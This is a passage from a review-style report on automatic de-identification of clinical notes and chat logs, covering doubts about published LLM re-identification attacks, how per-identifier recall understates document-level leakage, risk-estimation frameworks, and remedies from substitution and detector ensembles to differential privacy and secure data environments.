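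### Whether the attackers already knew the answers

Ochs and Habernal (2026), in *The Conundrum of Trustworthy Research on Attacking Personally Identifiable Information Removal Techniques*, argue that researchers have overestimated how easily language models can undo the removal of identifiers. They do not defend the removal tools, which they say offer no formal guarantee of privacy. They object that in the published attacks they examined, the attacker probably had access to the answer from somewhere other than the processed text. They describe three ways in which this happened:

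- **Press reports.** One team had GPT-4 name people in Swiss court rulings and succeeded in five cases out of seven. The team had supplied news articles about the cases, and the articles contained the names.
- **Fame.** Another team used GPT-3 to recognise 59% of the celebrities in biographies without names. The model had learned about the same celebrities from Wikipedia.
- **Memorisation.** A third team trained GPT-2 on original documents, then asked it to fill in the names that a tool had removed from them. It recovered up to 18% of the names in one collection. Versions trained only on the processed documents recovered none.

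Ochs and Habernal then ran a small test on text that their attacking model, gpt-oss-120b, was unlikely to have seen. They masked identifiers in 41 transcripts of new travel videos and 28 Czech court notices, and gave the model three guesses at each one. It recovered 19% of the masked items in the transcripts and 5.5% in the court notices. Many of these were places, such as New York, which was revealed by a mention of the "I Love NY gift shop". Others were recovered because the masking tool had missed one of several mentions of a name. The model never recovered the names that video makers gave when introducing themselves. On this evidence, cues reveal places far more readily than the identities of unknown people.

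Ochs and Habernal did not examine any of the three studies, and their objections do not affect all the results in this section equally. The 74% that Xin and colleagues report is largely unaffected. The exam questions are public, so a language model may have seen them in training, but the scoring model only had to compare two texts it was given. The usefulness scores are more doubtful, because a model that remembers an exam question can answer it without the patient's description. That could partly explain why the model answered 44% correctly with no description.

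The results of Oh and colleagues are more open to doubt, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have recognised some of the European Court of Human Rights cases and recalled who was involved. The judgments are on the public web, and Ochs and Habernal say language models were probably trained on them. Oh and colleagues used generated text for the online posts, but this does not fully solve the problem. Ochs and Habernal point out that if two language models tend to produce the same typical details, one may guess what the other made up for that reason alone. RAT-Bench has this weakness too, since GPT-4.1 both wrote the texts and attacked them.

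Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their models had probably seen Hacker News and Reddit posts in training, though they doubt that the models had seen LinkedIn profiles. They argue that memory alone would not explain why results improved when a model was allowed to reason for longer. This is only partly convincing, because in the LinkedIn test longer reasoning raised recall from 36% to 45% at 99% precision but made no difference at 90% precision. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) gives their argument some indirect support, because it found that much apparent recall of personal details was reconstruction from cues in the prompt.

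Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a failure. Ochs and Habernal say that no removal tool can protect a name that newspapers have already printed, so recovering it is not evidence against the tool. That is fair as a judgment of the tool, but the patient can still be harmed. In Sweeney's study, news stories about accidents led to hospital records containing sensitive diagnoses that the newspaper had not printed. Using public information this way is harmless only if the record adds nothing to it, and a clinical note nearly always adds something.

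Ochs and Habernal conclude that only private text could show how well such attacks work, and that researchers outside the institutions that hold it usually cannot get it. Their own university's ethics board refused their request to use leaked documents. Hospital researchers have easier access to private text. Jiang and colleagues, who predicted patients' boroughs from de-identified notes in New York, used private records that their model is very unlikely to have seen before the study. The objection about memorisation therefore does not apply to their result, but outsiders would find it hard to check because the records are private.

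## How far automatic de-identification can be relied on

Most of the test results so far give the share of identifiers that a tool removed. Patients need to know the share of notes, or of whole patient files, in which the tool missed nothing, because one missed name can identify a person even if the tool removed every other identifier. That share is much lower than the share of identifiers removed.

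### From items to documents

If a tool finds each identifier with probability *r*, independently of the others, it finds all *n* identifiers in a note with probability *r*ⁿ. For a note with 55 identifiers and a recall (*r*) of 97.5%, this is 0.975⁵⁵, or about 0.25, so only about one such note in four has no miss. Fifty-five is a realistic number for a hospital discharge summary, as the 494 summaries in one of Burkin's tests had about 59 identifiers each.

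| Recall per identifier | Chance of no miss, 10 identifiers | 55 identifiers | 200 identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 6% | 0.004% |
| 97.5% | 78% | 25% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 58% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

The last column could represent a patient with several notes on file. Length alone can therefore make the same tool look safe or unsafe. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026), a benchmark in Russian and English, reports both recall and the share of texts with a leak because its long documents contain 26 to 30 personal details each on average, while its short texts contain about one.

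In practice, misses are not independent. A tool that doesn't recognise a surname will probably miss it every time it appears, which concentrates the misses in a few notes and leaves more notes clean than the formula predicts. An error that occurs once in every note leaves fewer clean. With 55 identifiers per note and 97.5% recall, the average is 1.4 misses per note. At that average, the share of clean notes could be anywhere from zero, if every note had at least one miss, to 97.5%, if the tool missed everything in one note out of 40 and nothing in the rest.

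The Greek tool evaluated in *Morpheus* removed 96.6% of the 7,937 identifiers in 500 computer-generated discharge summaries, which had about 16 each. The formula predicts that 42% of the summaries would keep at least one identifier, and 42% did. The match is partly luck, because the misses were far from random. Of the 271 identifiers that at least partly survived, 197 were the hospital's name or address in its letterhead.

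Most of these leaks would do little harm. Only 52 notes kept anything tied to the patient, usually a fragment such as the month and year of an earlier event. Three notes kept a complete detail: two relatives' phone numbers and a companion's surname. A count of leaking notes is therefore more useful with a list of what leaked.

#### Language models told exactly what to remove

The gap between items and documents also appears when a model has a precise list of what to remove. Kim, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Privasis*, generated medical, legal, financial and personal records about invented people. Each record came with an instruction to delete certain details or make them vaguer, with about three targets on average. The researchers counted a detail as leaked in any of three cases:

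- its value still appeared word for word
- another model could guess it exactly from the cleaned text
- that model's guess from the cleaned text was at least as close to the truth as its guess from the original

| Model | Details handled, standard set | Whole records, standard set | Details handled, hard set | Whole records, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92% | 75% | 80% | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 74% | 79% | 16% |
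| DeepSeek R1 | 89% | 72% | 76% | 15% |
| Small model trained for the task | 87% | 73% | 73% | 14% |

On the standard set, the small model handled a share of details five percentage points lower than o3's, but it handled almost as many whole records, so its misses must have been concentrated in fewer records.

Neither set is representative of ordinary records. The standard set contains only records that the team's multi-step procedure had cleaned perfectly, and the hard set contains only records on which it had failed. Instructions in the hard set also more often named a whole group of details, such as everything about a patient's burnout, so the model had to work out which passages belonged to it. The models date from 2025, and those of late 2026 would probably do better. But the models also had an advantage over a hospital's tool, because each instruction specified what was sensitive in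 that record.

#### Why common kinds can leak most

The details that the models in *Privasis* most often failed to hide were names and dates, which software usually finds best. Nearly every record contains names and dates, so even a low miss rate can produce more misses than a higher rate does for rarer kinds of information.

In the Antwerp test on real notes, Hellemans and colleagues' tagger had a recall of 94.7% on 296 names of health care organisations and 72.7% on 31 professions. It missed professions about five times as often, but because there were far fewer of them, it left the equivalent of only about eight in the notes, compared with about 16 organisation names.

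In *Privasis*, names and dates were the most common failures, but only by a narrow margin. Full names made up 2.7% of o3's failures and surnames 1.8%, and the other failures were spread over a very long list of details. Kim and colleagues do not say how many names the models had to remove, so their ranking is not evidence that names are harder to hide than other details. A hospital that wants to reduce the number of leaks should still start with the common kinds, but it may need to start elsewhere if it wants to protect the patients most at risk.

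### What a test score leaves out

All these figures count only identifiers that somebody marked. The annotators in Houston, for instance, overlooked 227 identifiers in ten notes. Suppose the note with 55 marked identifiers has three more that the annotators missed, and the tool removes each of these half the time. The chance that the tool removes every identifier in the note then falls from 25% to about 3%.

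Tests built on artificial identifiers have a similar blind spot. Burkin made his discharge summaries by filling the blanks left by an earlier de-identification, so any identifier it had missed would count as ordinary text. In the Greek test, the language model that wrote the notes also marked the identifiers, and two clinicians then corrected its marks separately. Their agreement was 0.998 out of 1, but this doesn't make the marks nearly certain to be right, because both clinicians started from the same draft and neither had to find the identifiers from scratch.

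A tool's score also depends on the notes used to test it. The Stanford tagger tested by Posada and colleagues did clearly worse on another institution's notes. A hospital that adopts a tool based on someone else's test doesn't know whether the tool will perform as well on its own notes.

Finally, a detector's score does not fall when it misses a kind of information that nobody marked. In *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 400 German cardiology letters. They deliberately left all dates in place and excluded them from their protection scores, although dates made up 85% of the identifying words. They disclose this and recommend shifting the dates before release, but anyone who reads only their headline figure would miss it.

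### Measuring the risk to patients instead

In *A unified framework for evaluating the risk of re-identification*, Scaiano, Middleton and colleagues (2016) proposed measuring safety by the estimated probability that someone identifies the patient, rather than by recall.

All-or-nothing recall is a stricter kind of recall for direct identifiers. Under it, a document counts as protected only if the tool removed every direct identifier. On an older i2b2 benchmark, a rule-based tool found 80% of the direct identifiers but fully protected only 19% of the documents. For names alone, the figures were 79% and 36%.

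Their estimate of the risk from direct identifiers is:

risk = *A* × [1 − ∏(1 − *h* × *wᵢ* × (1 − *rᵢ*))]

The product ∏ runs over the kinds of direct identifier. For each kind *i*, *wᵢ* is the share of documents that contain it and *rᵢ* is the all-or-nothing recall. The number *h* is the chance that a reader can tell a missed identifier from the invented substitutes around it, and *A* is the chance that anyone tries.

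Suppose every note contains a name, 90% contain a record number, and all-or-nothing recall is 95% for names and 97% for record numbers. About 7.6% of notes then leak at least one. Scaiano and colleagues set *h* at 0.1, based on earlier experiments with readers, and this reduces the risk to about 0.8%. If the chance of an attempt is 30%, the risk falls to 0.2%.

For indirect identifiers, they assumed that at least two different ones must leak from the same document before anyone can identify the patient. They compared the resulting risk of identification with a limit of 20%, which corresponds to each patient being indistinguishable from four others.

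They then tried the method on 120 notes from the University of Michigan. The tool's ordinary recall was 97.6% on direct identifiers and 87.6% on indirect ones. The estimated risks were 0.74% and 0.22%, both within the limits they had set.

Much of that reassurance comes from *h* and *A*, which describe readers and circumstances rather than the tool. At 97.6% recall, the tool must have left about 45 direct identifiers in the 120 notes. The researchers chose *A* by judgement, using a checklist that covered the recipient's security, contracts, motives and skills. They applied *h* only where recall was high enough, because substitutes hide missed names better when few are missed.

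The method also covers only the identifiers the team set out to find. Its indirect identifiers were dates, ages, places and organisations, so Ruth Marsh's job, accident and diagnosis would add nothing to the estimated risk. Scaiano and colleagues acknowledge that with a very rare disease, one indirect identifier may be enough to identify a patient. Four of the eight researchers had a financial interest in a company that develops de-identification software.

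Even so, they usefully separate what a tool removes from what a reader could do with the remaining text, and a hospital can act on either.

### Remedies that change the text

#### Realistic substitutes

Realistic substitutes mainly protect the names, dates and phone numbers that the tool missed. They don't protect unusual details, such as a mention of a falconer or a grandstand collapse, because the tool does not invent other jobs and accidents to hide them among.

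Ford and colleagues estimate that the chance of recognising a leaked identifier is close to zero, citing two studies in which even clinicians looking at their own notes could hardly do it. This may be too optimistic. Maier and colleagues point to the parrot attack, published later, which is designed to pick out identifiers that a system missed. In their own test, an attacker matched names in the released texts with a public list of common names. All the names the attacker got right were ones the detectors had missed, and none were recovered by working backwards from the substitutes.

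Substitutes also make over-redaction harder to notice. In the Greek test, three-quarters of the clinical terms that the tool damaged were drug names or eponyms, which are medical terms named after people. Deleting a term leaves a visible gap, but this tool replaced drug names with invented names of people, streets or places, so nothing in the note showed that a drug was missing.

#### Several detectors at once

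Combining detectors helps with any kind of information that at least one of them recognises. Maier and colleagues ran 13 detectors over the German letters and replaced everything that any of them flagged. This missed one of 2,800 mentions of people. It is the best result for names among the tests described here, although the names were artificial. The team had inserted them into letters from which the original names had already been removed.

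The results for other kinds of information were worse. At least one identifier of a type the researchers meant to replace remained in 9.5% of the letters, affecting 13.3% of the patients. The 13 detectors also changed about 13% of the ordinary words in the letters and 38% of those in a collection of company emails. In Arabic news and other texts, they found 88% of the words in people's names but only 61% of the words in identifiers of all kinds.

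Removing text only when two detectors agree would preserve more ordinary words but also miss more identifiers. In the emails, it raised the number of names left in the text from 152 to 1,816. In Maier's plain-language account, *The Text Beside the Image* (2026), the lead researcher's advice is to "spend on recall, not on cleverer replacement".

Burkin found a similar trade-off in the Boston nursing notes. Patterns, a language model and a trained tagger together missed 10 of 889 identifiers, but only about 54% of what they removed needed removing. Without the tagger, recall fell from 98.9% to 96.5% and precision rose from about 54% to 83%. The tagger helped mainly by catching place names.

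A second check helps only if it uses information the first one lacked. When Burkin asked the language model to review its own findings, the model rejected so many real identifiers that recall dropped from 96% to 71%. The Greek software has an independent guard that scans each finished note for anything shaped like an identifier, but it caught only two of the 271 that remained. It could not have caught hospital names, which have no distinctive shape.

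#### Local instructions and human review

Local instructions like those in the Houston experiment help with rare identifiers, provided that somebody knows what to list.

Human reviewers can in principle catch every kind of information, including a job or an accident that no tool has a label for, but they are slow. Two annotators needed more than 47 hours to de-identify 102 Dutch intensive-care notes by hand. At that rate, 100,000 notes would take about 46,000 hours.

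Hospitals therefore tend to review only some of the notes. The application that uses the Greek tool requires the user to review the notes that the guard flags, but the guard would have flagged at most two of the 210 notes that still contained identifying information. A random sample would do better, because it would also show how often the tool fails on notes that look clean.

#### Text rebuilt from approved terms

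A tool can also delete everything except text it classifies as harmless. This should help most with rare identifiers, since an unfamiliar pager number or building name is removed without anyone having to describe it first.

In *Balancing Privacy Protection and Reproducible Entity Extraction in Real-World Data*, Mochizuki, Ikeda and colleagues (2026) used this approach on cancer records from two Japanese hospitals.

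1. A version of BERT marked clinical terms and identifiers in the original note.
2. The software replaced every character with an asterisk.
3. It restored the clinical terms that BERT had marked, along with any words on a list of approved expressions.
4. It kept calendar dates, because researchers need to know when treatments happened.

Reviewers read 400 of the resulting texts and found no apparent direct identifiers. With a sample of this size, up to about 0.7% of all the texts could still contain one. The reviewers also read only the processed text, where a surname that looks like an ordinary word would be easy to miss.

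In the main types of cancer, the filter left a median of only 10% to 15% of characters hidden, so its approved list must be broad. The researchers have not published the list, because the method is the subject of a patent application. The software will also restore a name if BERT mislabels it as a clinical term, and in a test on 25 documents, only 55% of the items BERT extracted were correct.

The approach also makes records less useful for research. It usually hides expressions such as "not found", so a reader can't see that a doctor looked for something and ruled it out. It also doesn't protect a patient with a rare condition such as Erdheim-Chester disease if the condition's name is an approved clinical term, because the name stays visible.

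#### Noise

Of these remedies, only rewriting the text with random noise alters every kind of information, including diagnoses and contextual cues. The experiment with differential privacy on exam questions suggested that it is also the most destructive.

Miranda, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes*, tested differential privacy on the 102 Dutch notes, in which annotators had marked rare diseases and their treatments as identifying. One of their two methods represents each word as a list of numbers, adds random noise to them, and substitutes the word nearest to the result. The other picks a replacement at random from a list of similar words. The team tried both methods on the original notes and on notes from which a language model had already removed the identifiers. They then trained software on the processed notes to recognise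 drugs and disorders, and to tell whether a drug had caused a disorder.

| Treatment of the notes | Best score, drugs and disorders | Best score, drug side effects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Language model removes identifiers | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| Noise only | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Language model, then noise | 0.45 | 0.33 |

Only the last combination left less than 10% of the identifiers in the text, and most of the remaining ones were indirect. But it halved the usefulness of the notes. The scores in the two noise rows come from settings so weak (ε of 512 or more) that the mathematical guarantee offers no meaningful protection. Miranda and colleagues recommend removing identifiers first and adding noise afterwards. Their results support this approach over adding noise alone, but give little reason to add noise to notes that researchers need to read.

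### Remedies that restrict the reader

A hospital can also leave the text largely as it is and control who sees it. In the UK, this usually means a secure data environment, where researchers use the data without taking them away. Ford and colleagues compare it to a reference library.

Researchers need project approval, training and an employer who signs an agreement. They work on the hospital's or host's system, usually cannot bring in other data to match against the notes, and can take out only results that staff have checked. At the South London and Maudsley mental health trust, a patient-led committee reviews every application. Researchers have published more than 300 papers using the trust's system.

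Restricting access to notes reduces the risk from every kind of information, because it can keep out people with the motive and means to identify a patient, whatever detail they would have used. It protects patients least from those who are given access, since an approved researcher may happen to live near Ruth Marsh and recognise her from the falcons.

### The dispute over whether the result is acceptable

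Ford and colleagues conclude that the risk to patients is very low when de-identified notes stay in a secure environment. They multiply three probabilities: that the software misses an identifier, that an attacker recognises the missed identifier among the substitute ones, and that the attacker gains access to the environment. They put the first at about 1% to 3% and the other two near zero.

The first number is too low for this purpose because it is the miss rate per item, and the chance that a note of ordinary length contains at least one missed item is many times higher. The calculation also leaves out patients whom a reader recognises by their circumstances. Ford and colleagues discuss that danger elsewhere and say that nobody can yet quantify it for free text. Their conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the third number, which reflects how well the environment keeps people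 out.

They also point to the lack of known victims. A review of published attacks found only six on health data, none of them on clinical text. The one attack on data de-identified to a recognised standard identified about 0.013% of the people. Another study of the more than 90 million US health records leaked or hacked between 2019 and 2021 found no case where this led to re-identification or harm.

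This is weaker evidence than it seems. Someone who recognises a neighbour in a file has no reason to announce it, and a patient who loses a job may never learn why. The review of attacks is also from 2011, long before language models could read notes and search the web. The team includes staff from two organisations that run such systems.

Others, including the New York researchers who predicted patients' boroughs from de-identified notes, hold that removing identifiers and then sharing the notes is flawed in principle, because useful notes always retain some link to the patient. Both sides recommend vetting and auditing the people who read the notes. Ford and colleagues do not defend putting de-identified notes on the open internet, and know of no UK example. The two sides disagree about letting notes leave the hospital with few conditions attached, as US law allows, and about how much safety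 the word "de-identified" should imply.

Withholding clinical notes also hampers research on conditions that are described mainly in free text, especially in mental health. A UK citizens' jury supported sharing clinical text for research, provided the public could find out how researchers used it.

To make their case, people who trust controlled access would need to measure how often the controls fail. They could ask approved testers, some of whom know patients in the data, to try to recognise those patients inside the environment, and publish the results. They would also need to estimate how many patients a stranger using a current language model with web access could name if the notes leaked.

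Those who reject de-identification in principle would need to show that outsiders can name real patients from carefully de-identified notes, using only information available to them. The New York attack searched only a fairly short list of the hospital's own patients. Even the same low success rate would be much stronger evidence if the attack searched a whole city and checked whether the names were right. Nobody in this dispute has yet run either test.

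### What each user of a tool can claim

A hospital can claim what it has measured on its own notes. If reviewers read a random sample of 400 processed notes and find no direct identifier, it can say that probably fewer than about one note in 130 contains one that a reviewer would notice, but not that every note is clean. A measured leak rate doesn't fit well with Safe Harbor, which requires the hospital to remove the listed identifiers and doesn't allow for a percentage of misses. Expert determination suits it better, since the expert can weigh the leak rate together with the substitutes, the patients' unusual circumstances and the conditions of access. Under EU law, the hospital should not call the notes anonymous just because a tool has processed them.

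A researcher who receives the notes can say which tool processed them, how it performed on each kind of information, and how many documents still contained an identifier, but this doesn't justify treating the notes as anonymous or uploading them to an outside service. Researchers should report any name they come across, as secure environments usually require. They also have to allow for information the software deleted. After processing, only 31% of the Japanese cancer documents contained a readable tumour stage, but doctors may have recorded it in the others.

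A company that handles chat logs can usually claim the least. If it has tested the tool on a sample of its own logs, it can say it removed most names, email addresses and phone numbers. It can't say it removed health information unless the tool had a label for it and the test included it. It also can't say its users are unidentifiable, since RAT-Bench showed how often a few ordinary details single somebody out. The company should also measure leaks per user, because someone who has chatted for a year has left far more than 55 details. If it needs only statistics, it can share counts of conversations by topic, leaving out topics that only a handful of people raised.
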